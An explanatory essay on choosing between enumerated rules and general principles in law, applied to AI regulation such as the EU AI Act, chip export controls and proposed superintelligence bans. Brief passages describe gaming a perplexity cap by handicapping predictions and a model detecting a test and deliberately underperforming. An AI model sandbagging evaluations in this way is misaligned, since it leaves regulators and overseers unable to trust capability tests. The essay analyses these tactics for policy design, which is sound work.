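Courts give Congress wide latitude to choose between a list and a principle. Since the 1970s, lawyers and economists have tried to work out which costs less. They count officials' time, lawyers' fees, the harm a law fails to prevent and the useful activity it discourages.

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, argued that lawmakers should add detail to a rule only while it saves more than it costs. Detail makes disputes quicker to settle and violations easier to punish. But lawmakers have to agree on it, and it goes out of date sooner than general wording. Detailed rules also prohibit some conduct they should allow and miss some they should prohibit.

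### Three ways to ground a pilot

Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), developed this idea with a federal rule of 1959 that stopped airline pilots from flying once they turned sixty. Diver compared three possible versions:

- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday.
- Nobody may fly one if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly one if they fall into any of the categories in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on.

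A good rule, on this account, is transparent, accessible and congruent. It is transparent if its words have settled meanings, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. The birthday rule is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy pilots of sixty-one and lets some unfit pilots of fifty-nine keep flying. The unreasonable-risk rule matches the aim in theory, but two doctors may disagree about the same pilot. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be very hard to use.

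Diver suggested an experiment to measure these qualities, in which a sample of readers would apply the rule to hypothetical cases. The share of answers that matched the author's own would measure congruence, the readers' agreement with one another would measure transparency, and the time they took would measure accessibility. Diver thought these measures would be expensive and imperfect, but they separate two faults that people tend to confuse, being unclear and being bad, since readers can all agree on what a bad rule means.

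Exceptions don't remove the trade-off. If the agency lets "reasonably healthy" pilots fly past sixty, the rule becomes vague again. It could instead require them to pass a weightlifting test, which is a clear standard but a poor measure of whether they can fly safely.

Diver judges rules on four measures, loosely following Ehrlich and Posner: how far people comply, how many cases the rule misclassifies, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply. Precise wording replaces mistakes by the people applying a rule with mistakes by the person who wrote it. The agency can correct its mistakes later, but amending a rule takes work, and losses continue in the meantime. The pilots had to wait until 2007 for Congress to raise their retirement age to 65.

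Which cost matters most depends on the subject. Offences that are easy to hide, such as carrying hazardous chemicals unsafely, call for clear rules, because inspectors see few violations and need to deal with them quickly. Flexible or complex wording is justified where a misclassification would have serious consequences. Diver also expects standards for granting licences to be vaguer than outright prohibitions, because the main readers of licensing standards are officials, who have to predict complicated future conduct. A large legislature, which has trouble agreeing on detail, will often settle for a phrase like "unreasonable risk" and leave a smaller body to work out what it means, as Congress did in TSCA in 1976.

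### How often does the question come up?

Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so which is cheaper depends on how often the law is applied, as Kaplow argued in a 1992 article. Suppose a rule costs $900,000 more to write than a standard but saves $300 in legal advice and argument each time it is used. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 3,000 uses.

Most of the relevant uses of a law happen outside court. A firm applies the law whenever it asks a lawyer whether it may pour something down a drain, even if nobody sues. Some firms will find advice too expensive and guess, so a clear rule that is cheap to get advice on can also change behaviour more than a standard with the same content.

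In hazardous waste, for example, thousands of garages and dry cleaners handle the same few solvents in much the same way, so it makes sense to study those solvents once and publish the answer. Such a study would probably not be worthwhile for a chemical that one laboratory throws away every few years. On this reasoning, EPA was right to write detailed rules for methylene chloride but would be wrong to do so for every chemical on its inventory.

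Frequency is a less helpful guide when disasters are rare. Hardly anyone will ever have to ask whether a device is an atomic weapon, so Kaplow's argument favours a standard, and Congress did write one. But the argument only concerns the cheapest way to give people an answer, and a wrong answer about a bomb could do so much harm that the savings on advice hardly matter.

### Stealing electricity

In *Incomplete Law* (2003), the law professor Katharina Pistor and the economist Chenggang Xu ask who should fill the gaps that any wording leaves. They call a law complete if it specifies every harmful act so clearly that nobody has to interpret it, and they think no general, lasting law can be complete. Some laws name particular acts but miss others, which corresponds roughly to the enumerated ban. Others describe a harmful result without specifying the acts that cause it, which corresponds roughly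 to the principled definition.

Their best example is electricity. In the late nineteenth century, some Germans connected their homes to the power lines without paying. German law defined theft as taking another person's asset, and the country's highest court acquitted them because electricity was not an "asset". The court thought that stretching the word by analogy would mean punishing people for something no law prohibited. The legislature added a separate offence in 1900. English and American courts were more willing to convict, but in 1993 an English court refused to extend the electricity cases to people who had fraudulently used telephone lines. By 1978 New York had stopped naming the things a thief might take and had made "theft of services" a crime, which covers unpaid bus rides as well as power.

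Pistor and Xu then match the gap-filler to the kind of harm:

- The legislature should do it where drafters can describe the harmful acts in advance and it would be unfair to make the rule afterwards, as in most criminal law.
- Courts should do it where the acts are too varied to describe and the damage stays contained. A company director's disloyalty, for example, mainly hurts that company's shareholders.
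- A regulator should do it where technology changes too fast for the legislature and the harm would spread too widely to wait for a lawsuit. Medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations are their examples.

A regulator can inspect, investigate and stop an activity before anyone is hurt, whereas a court has to wait for somebody to bring a case. But inspectors are expensive, so the regulator must be able to standardise at least some of the dangerous acts by describing them in terms that fit many cases. Protection is weakest when the potential harm is large and nobody yet knows which acts will cause it. For this situation, Pistor and Xu propose letting the regulator bring new activities under control as evidence appears, which is a listing power.

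The weak point of the argument in *Law enforcement under incomplete law* is that Pistor and Xu (2002) openly assume legislatures, courts and regulators all try to serve the public. They set aside lobbying and corruption as secondary. They also accept that a regulator may stop useful activity by mistake. A regulator also loses much of its advantage if, like EPA under TSCA, it must first prove the danger to a court.

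### An invented example: fireworks

Suppose a country wants to keep dangerous fireworks off the market. The figures are made up, and amounts of money are in millions of dollars.

Manufacturers bring out two new dangerous types a year (v = 2). If the country uses a list, adding each type costs 1 (A = 1) and takes three years (T = 3). Until it is listed, each type causes injuries costing 0.5 a year (h = 0.5). Each new type therefore costs 1 + (0.5 × 3) = 2.5, and the list costs v(A + hT) = 2 × 2.5 = 5 a year.

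The country could instead ban any firework likely to injure a careful user. This principle would cover new types immediately, but it would lead to 20 disputes a year (n), each costing 0.2 (c). Wrong decisions and the loss of safe fireworks that nervous manufacturers withdraw would cost another 1.5 (e). The principle would therefore cost nc + e = 5.5.

The list costs slightly less than the principle. The two cost the same when 2.2 new types appear each year, and above that rate the principle is cheaper. The result is just as sensitive to delay, because the list is no longer cheaper if adding a type takes more than three and a half years.

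More new types may also mean more disputes under the principle. If each type brings ten disputes a year, the break-even rises from 2.2 new types to 3. So rapid change favours a principle less strongly than the simple formula implies, particularly if judges have to start from scratch with each product.

Now suppose that the products are more dangerous and everything else stays the same:

| Yearly harm from each unlisted type | Yearly cost of the list | Yearly cost of the principle | Longest delay at which the list is no dearer |
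|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 3.5 years |
| 5 | 32 | 5.5 | About 4 months |
| 50 | 302 | 5.5 | About 13 days |

In the last row, delay accounts for 300 of the 302, so only a shorter delay would save much, even if the paperwork were free. DEA's thirty-day notice for temporary drug listings would be fast enough for the middle row but not for the last one. An average yearly harm of 50 can come from constant injuries or from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $50 billion disaster.

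The table understates the principle's cost, since some people will break or misread it, which does more harm when the product is deadlier. But even if the principle let through a tenth of the harm that the list does, it would cost 8.5 in the middle row and 35.5 in the last, still far less than the list.

The country might do even better by adopting the general ban and publishing a list of examples with it. Suppose the examples cut the disputes from 20 to 5 and the cost of errors from 1.5 to 1. Listing two types a year would cost 2, the remaining disputes 1 and the errors 1, for a total of 4. Delays in updating the list would do little damage, because the general ban would already cover new types.

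### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the formula, the rate at which new types appear does not depend on the law. In the drug trade, however, substitutes often appear because of a ban. If every second listing prompted a manufacturer to design another dangerous firework, the two new types a year would become four, and the list would cost 10. If every listing prompted one, the number would grow without limit. A principle gives manufacturers much less reason to design substitutes, because they are already illegal.

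It also assumes that somebody will use the listing power. The power in section 51 of the Atomic Energy Act has gone unused largely because it hasn't been needed, but an agency that lacks the will to list things can delay forever. If the imaginary country never listed half of its dangerous fireworks, ten of them would be on sale after ten years. Together they would cause harm worth 5 a year, as much as the whole list was supposed to cost, and the harm would keep rising.

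Lobbying affects both designs. A rule for one activity can reflect that activity's particular costs and benefits, but Mahoney and Sanchirico point out in *General and Specific Legal Rules* that the rule-maker usually has to get that information from the firms it regulates. Those firms have good reason to slant it. A fireworks company can focus on keeping one product off the list, while the people that product might injure don't know in advance who they will be.

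A standard has a different weakness, which is that large firms can manipulate it. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator that watches what firms do before deciding what to require of them. This helps the regulator learn what precautions cost, but a large firm can influence the result, for example by holding back on safety to make it look expensive. Firms cannot influence a rule in this way if it is fixed in advance. General wording therefore does not prevent industry influence, especially in a market with a few very large companies.

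The formula works worst for irreversible harm. In the model, damage stops when the ban begins, but PCBs stayed in the Great Lakes long after production ended, and nobody can withdraw a weapon design once it is published. An average also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to frequent small losses, although a country can recover from the small ones. A principle that courts enforce only after the harm occurs may be no better than a list, because there may be nobody left to sue or no damages worth recovering. This is a reason to require permission in advance for the most dangerous activities, even when the expected costs look similar.

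### Should a law mention the technology at all?

Lawyers who work on computers and communications have had much the same argument under the name of technology neutrality, the idea that a law should describe conduct or effects rather than equipment. Utah's 1995 digital signature law shows why the idea appeals. The law was built around one method, public-key cryptography, but most people ended up signing in simpler ways, such as clicking a button. Utah repealed it in 2006. A 2000 federal law instead recognises any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person adopts with the intent to sign.

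Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, finds several aims behind the call for technology-neutral regulation, including treating people alike online and offline, not favouring one technology over its rivals, and writing laws that last. A law can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. Koops supports abstract wording only as far as it leaves people reasonably certain of what the law requires. This is the same trade-off between congruence and transparency that Diver describes.

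Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, doubts that technology-neutral drafting can do all that its supporters hope. New technology may need a rule of its own, or it may make an existing rule uncertain in its application, too broad, too narrow or pointless. Neutral wording helps with some of these problems, but it can worsen the uncertainty, and it cannot supply a rule about a harm nobody had considered. It may also rest on hidden technical assumptions, as the Delaney Clause did on the sensitivity of 1950s laboratories.

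In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*, Ohm (2010) defends laws that name a technology on the grounds that they go out of date, so the legislature has to reconsider them when the technology changes. The American law on pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialled from a telephone, was written for telephones. In 2001 Congress extended it to the internet by adding "routing" and "addressing" information. That wording now applies, without a fresh debate about each technology, to communications that can reveal far more about a person than a list of phone numbers.

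Ohm's argument is strongest where the law gives the government a power, because the power then lapses unless somebody can justify it again. It is weaker for a ban on something dangerous. If that ban goes out of date, the dangerous thing becomes lawful, and its makers need only block new legislation to keep it that way.

The same asymmetry affects laws with a fixed expiry date. An expiry date makes it easier to accept a crude rule before there is good evidence, and forces a review once there is some. Each deadline for renewing DEA's temporary order on fentanyl-related substances was an opportunity to correct the definition, but the order could also have lapsed by accident.

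Renewal costs money too. After ten years the fireworks list would have 20 entries. If each expired after five years and cost as much to renew as to add, the country would spend another 4 a year on renewals, nearly doubling the cost of the list. It could avoid most of that expense by renewing the entries together, or by permanently banning fireworks that injure careful users and letting only technical details, such as a limit on the weight of powder, expire.

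## Which designs are AI laws and proposals using?

AI laws and proposals use all of these designs, sometimes several in one statute. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a list of forbidden practices, a longer list of "high-risk" uses that carry extra duties, and a numerical threshold for the most powerful models. Different bodies can amend each part.

### Europe's list of forbidden practices

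Article 5 of the Act is an enumerated ban. In its original form it covered eight practices:

- manipulating people, through subliminal or deceptive techniques, into decisions that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
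- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building facial recognition databases by collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer such things as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
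- identifying people in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions such as a search for a missing person

Some of these entries work like small principles. The first, as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*, applies to techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour, so it could cover a manipulative product that nobody had thought of in 2024. But Article 5 does not prohibit practices outside its list, however harmful they are.

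"Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic naked one, soon exposed a gap. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover them, because the apps don't manipulate their victims into doing anything.

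That report was the first of a series. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out the Commission's duty to assess each year whether the list of bans needs changing. The Commission looks for practices that violate fundamental rights or EU values, that Article 5 does not cover, and that other EU laws do not adequately address. For the first review, it sorted 3,791 incidents recorded between January 2024 and May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and roughly two thirds of those were relevant to Article 5.

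Only slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to the Commission's public consultation proposed adding bans to the list. Most member states thought it was too early to judge, because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and authorities could not enforce them until August 2026. One suggested banning AI systems intended to develop malware, but the Commission thought other laws adequately covered that risk.

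The review cannot change the list in Article 5, which only new legislation can amend. It ends in a report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. The evidence was also a year old when the Commission published it in May 2026.

### The first amendment

By then Parliament and the Council had already agreed to amend Article 5 by another route, a bill the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. The Commission's proposal contained no new bans. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council added one on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material in March 2026, and Parliament put forward an equivalent ban on intimate images. Euronews (2026) attributes the measure partly to fake images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, that circulated in early May.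 Those images may have helped secure the deal, but the Council had added its ban two months earlier.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, added two entries to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Euronews reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

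Nine months from the Council's text to a working ban is fast for legislation, and that speed probably depended on a suitable bill being open at the time. The yearly review would have been slower, because it would only have led to a recommendation and then to another bill. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, argues that legislators rushed the new bans and should have used the review instead.

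The new entries add a purpose test to the list. A company may not supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. It also may not supply one that makes such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A person or business breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

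An app that advertises that it can undress people in pictures fails the first test. A general image generator fails the second if users can repeatedly get such pictures from it and its developer has no adequate filter. If a model produces them only after significant technical changes, the ban probably does not cover the developer, but it does cover a business that makes those changes and uses the result. The ban does not cover a shop's virtual fitting room that keeps intimate parts hidden, an obvious cartoon, or a change to the brightness of an existing picture.

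The legislators had to add an entry to the regulation's list, but they wrote part of it as a principle. The explanatory text treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A filter that is good enough in 2026 may therefore fall short of this standard a few years later without any change to the law.

The purpose test resembles the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty, but European legislators could ask for more than good intentions because an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can check its output before a user sees it. A chemical manufacturer has no similar way to make chlorine that purifies water but cannot poison anyone.

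### What the Commission can change by itself

The Commission has no power to add to Article 5, but it does have power over two other parts of the Act:

| Part of the AI Act | Effect | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Bans the listed practices | Parliament and the Council, by legislation |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Allows the listed uses if systems meet safety and other requirements | The Commission, within eight fixed areas |
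| The eight areas themselves | Limit what the Commission may list | Parliament and the Council, by legislation |
| Computing threshold in Article 51 | Presumes that a model is powerful enough for extra duties | The Commission |

The eight areas in Annex III include education, employment, essential services, policing and border control. The Commission can add a use in one of these areas if that use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a high risk if this does not lower the overall level of protection. The July regulation postponed the requirements for these uses until December 2027.

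The Commission has promised to monitor deepfakes in political disinformation campaigns and chatbots that offer emotional support, but its power to add listed uses may extend only to the deepfakes. They don't clearly match a listed use, but they fall within the area of justice and democratic processes, so the Commission could add a use that covers them. The chatbots mostly fall outside the listed uses too. None of the eight areas is plainly about mental health, so Parliament and the Council might have to legislate before the Commission could list them.

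This is a listing power like the one in section 51 of the Atomic Energy Act, but the legislature keeps a stronger check. A change takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Under the *Chadha* ruling, the US Congress cannot keep such a veto. The Commission's power lasts for five years at a time and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

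The findings are harder to make than those in section 51, where a physicist can determine whether a material releases substantial atomic energy. The Commission has to compare the harm from different uses of software, and much of its evidence so far consists of short summaries of press reports.

The computing threshold is easier to apply. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. Training on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

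Computing power is a proxy for capability, and it can miss capable models. A common estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and by the number of tokens in its training data. For DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model released in December 2024, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

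The threshold is already out of date. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026), and the Commission had still not committed to using its power to update it. EPA was similarly slow to use its powers under TSCA.

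The closest nuclear precedent for a computing threshold is the adjustable concentration limit for transuranic waste. A nanocurie of plutonium is as hazardous today as it was when Congress wrote that limit, but the same amount of computing produces a more capable model every year as training methods improve. A fixed computing threshold therefore becomes a less accurate measure of danger over time, even if nobody tries to evade it.

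### Chips made to fit the rule

American export controls on AI chips show what happens when companies do design around a threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell certain chips to China, in order to limit its ability to train advanced AI. The rule applied to a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation.
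- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

The second condition made some sense, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100 needed a licence because it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, giving it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a link of 400 gigabytes a second. It later did the same with the much faster H100, selling a version called the H800.

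In October 2023 the department dropped the link speed from the test. A data centre chip now needed a licence if its processing score was at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test was meant to stop companies from avoiding the licence requirement by selling several small chips to do the work of a large one. If Nvidia had split the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have scored 1,664 on about 275 square millimetres, a density of about 6, and would still have needed a licence. A second tier set lower thresholds for less powerful chips, starting at a score of 2,400 for most large ones.

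| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 change, and the chip's score is just below 2,400. It calculates slowly but has fast memory and a fast link, which suits it to running a finished model for users. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. Officials had dropped link speed as a proxy eighteen months earlier, and now they brought it back and added memory speed. They began to allow sales again that summer.

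Drug makers respond to a list of banned molecules in much the same way. But Nvidia worked openly and within the law, and its engineers knew from the official thresholds exactly what the company could sell. The government could also respond faster than EPA can under TSCA, because export rules are exempt from most of the usual procedure for making regulations. The government still took a year to close the first gap, and Nvidia sold large numbers of A800s and H800s in the meantime. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

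Inspectors can measure a chip's speed, which is listed on its data sheet and doesn't depend on who owns it. But the danger that worried the government comes from the models people train on thousands of such chips, and no property of a single chip closely tracks that danger.

### A limit on perplexity

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested measuring the model instead of the hardware. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

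Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gave the four words that came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

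A perplexity limit has an advantage over a limit on computation because it would account for more efficient training methods, which lower a model's perplexity without increasing the computation used.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

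A company might do that by blending each of the model's predictions half and half with a random guess from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The probability of each correct word would roughly halve, so the perplexity in the example would rise from 4 to about 8, and the model would look much weaker. But the words would stay in the same order of likelihood, so if the model always writes its top choice, its answers would not change. An inspector with full access would spot anything this crude, but a company could build a subtler handicap into the training.

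Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a reward for success. This can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The limit would then change how companies build powerful models, but might not make the models less powerful.

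The proposal works somewhat like TSCA's post-2016 rules for new chemicals, which make a company wait until EPA has judged the risk. But it would be an agreement among companies, with no regulator to judge the risk. Chemicals also differ from AI in that a chemist cannot make a solvent look less toxic in a test without changing the solvent.

### Defining superintelligence in order to ban it

Other proposals would use a general principle to forbid the most dangerous systems. At the start of September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, before releasing its full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). They unveiled the legislation on September 23.

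Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, define superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition would be illegal to develop or deploy:

- Its abilities "match or exceed" those of the human mind in a broad range of fields, or would do so after an easy modification.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

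The summary's first definition covers a system that can "match" human ability, whereas *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it as covering a system that "exceeds" human ability, which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. Under the summary's wording, the best models already on sale arguably qualify, because they match skilled people at a wide range of intellectual work. A court would have to decide what counts as a broad range and whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert. Until then, a developer could not be sure whether its current product was a crime.

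The bill is structured much like the Atomic Energy Act. It would ban superintelligence outright, as section 92 of the Act bans private atomic weapons, and require federal approval before companies deployed other advanced systems. Development of those systems would pause until a new federal department wrote the rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

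Section 92 depends on a device's principal purpose. That test would be useless for superintelligence, because a company building it could truthfully say that it wanted to cure diseases. Sanders and Casar therefore rely on capability, which is much harder to establish than the presence of plutonium. A laboratory can identify plutonium without setting off a bomb, and a second laboratory will get the same answer. Nobody can reliably read a model's abilities from the billions of numbers that make it up, so evaluators have to give it tasks and see what it does.

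A poor test result may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluators prompted it badly, or that it detected the test and performed below its ability. Connecting the model to better tools may also add to its abilities later. The phrase "can easily be modified" presumably covers this, but applying it requires predicting the results of work that nobody has done yet. The second definition is even harder to test, because no evaluator could safely let a model try to overthrow a government.

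Katalina Hernandez, who writes about AI law, argues that a ban defined by outcome triggers too late. If the law forbids systems able to overpower humanity, authorities can prove a violation only after someone has built one, when prosecution might achieve nothing. Attaching the ban to things that appear earlier, such as particular capabilities or development methods, would help.

The counterargument is that detailed lists miss the policy goal. Suppose a law banned systems that copy themselves to other computers, resist being switched off or design their own successors. A company could avoid all three and still build a system that nobody could control, in a way the drafters hadn't thought of. The law might also force it to abandon a harmless research project that happened to fit the list.

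Each side correctly identifies the other's weakness, and the chemical weapons treaty suggests a way to use both approaches. Its general principle determines what is illegal, while inspectors use its Schedules to decide where to look. An AI law could similarly forbid the development of superintelligence in general terms and list warning signs that require a company to stop and report. But the Schedules work because a chemical's identity does not change between inspections, whereas a list of warning signs would depend on tests that evaluators are still inventing.

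Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, proposes setting safety standards without defining superintelligence. A company would have to show that its system met the standards whether or not the system was superintelligent. American law treats food additives similarly. A company cannot use a new additive until FDA has found it safe, so the law does not need to define "poison".

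This would spare legislators the hardest definition, but they would still have to define which systems must meet the standards, probably by using a threshold such as computing power, since few people want federal safety reviews of simple systems such as spam filters. A mistake in that threshold would do less damage than a mistake in a criminal ban, because a harmless system that crossed it could still win approval. The standards would also have to apply during development to answer Hernandez's objection, because a system might cause harm before its developer applied to release it.

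AI also differs from food in the evidence available to regulators. FDA can ask for rat feeding studies, which toxicologists have refined for decades, but no test can yet show that a very capable model will stay under human control. A regulator that demanded such proof would in effect ban all very capable models, at least for now. If it accepted weaker evidence, the outcome would depend on its judgement, much as EPA's decisions depend on how it interprets "unreasonable risk".

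The bill has little chance of becoming law in its present form. Cappelletti reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but that the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on milder AI rules. If the bill lapses when the present Congress ends in early January, its sponsors could try again once Democrats control both houses.

### When could the government block a model?

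Anthropic's draft bill is at the other extreme. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state AI laws. Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026, while Anthropic was circulating it confidentially in Congress.

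Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

One argument for making the government go to court is that an agency able to block any model it disliked could favour one company over another or punish a developer for political reasons. A judge would make the agency explain its decision. The court requirement would also protect useful products from officials' unsupported fears.

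But Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, as the original TSCA did, and EPA restricted very few existing chemicals under that law. The closest match in TSCA is section 7, which lets EPA go straight to court in an emergency. Section 7 supplements EPA's ordinary powers, while the draft's emergency test would be the only way to block a model.

The government could find it harder to show that a risk is "imminent" than that it is "catastrophic". Suppose tests found that a model could guide a beginner through most of the steps in making a dangerous virus. The government could argue convincingly that many people might die if somebody misused the model. To show that the risk was imminent, it might also have to show that somebody was likely to misuse the model soon, which the tests could not establish. The company would hold much of the other evidence.

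Under section 7 of TSCA, a court can order a recall of a chemical, and the company can usually get at least some of it back. But once a developer has published a model's weights, people can copy them indefinitely and no recall will work. The government would have to gather its evidence, file a case and win an order before the release date, which the developer chooses.
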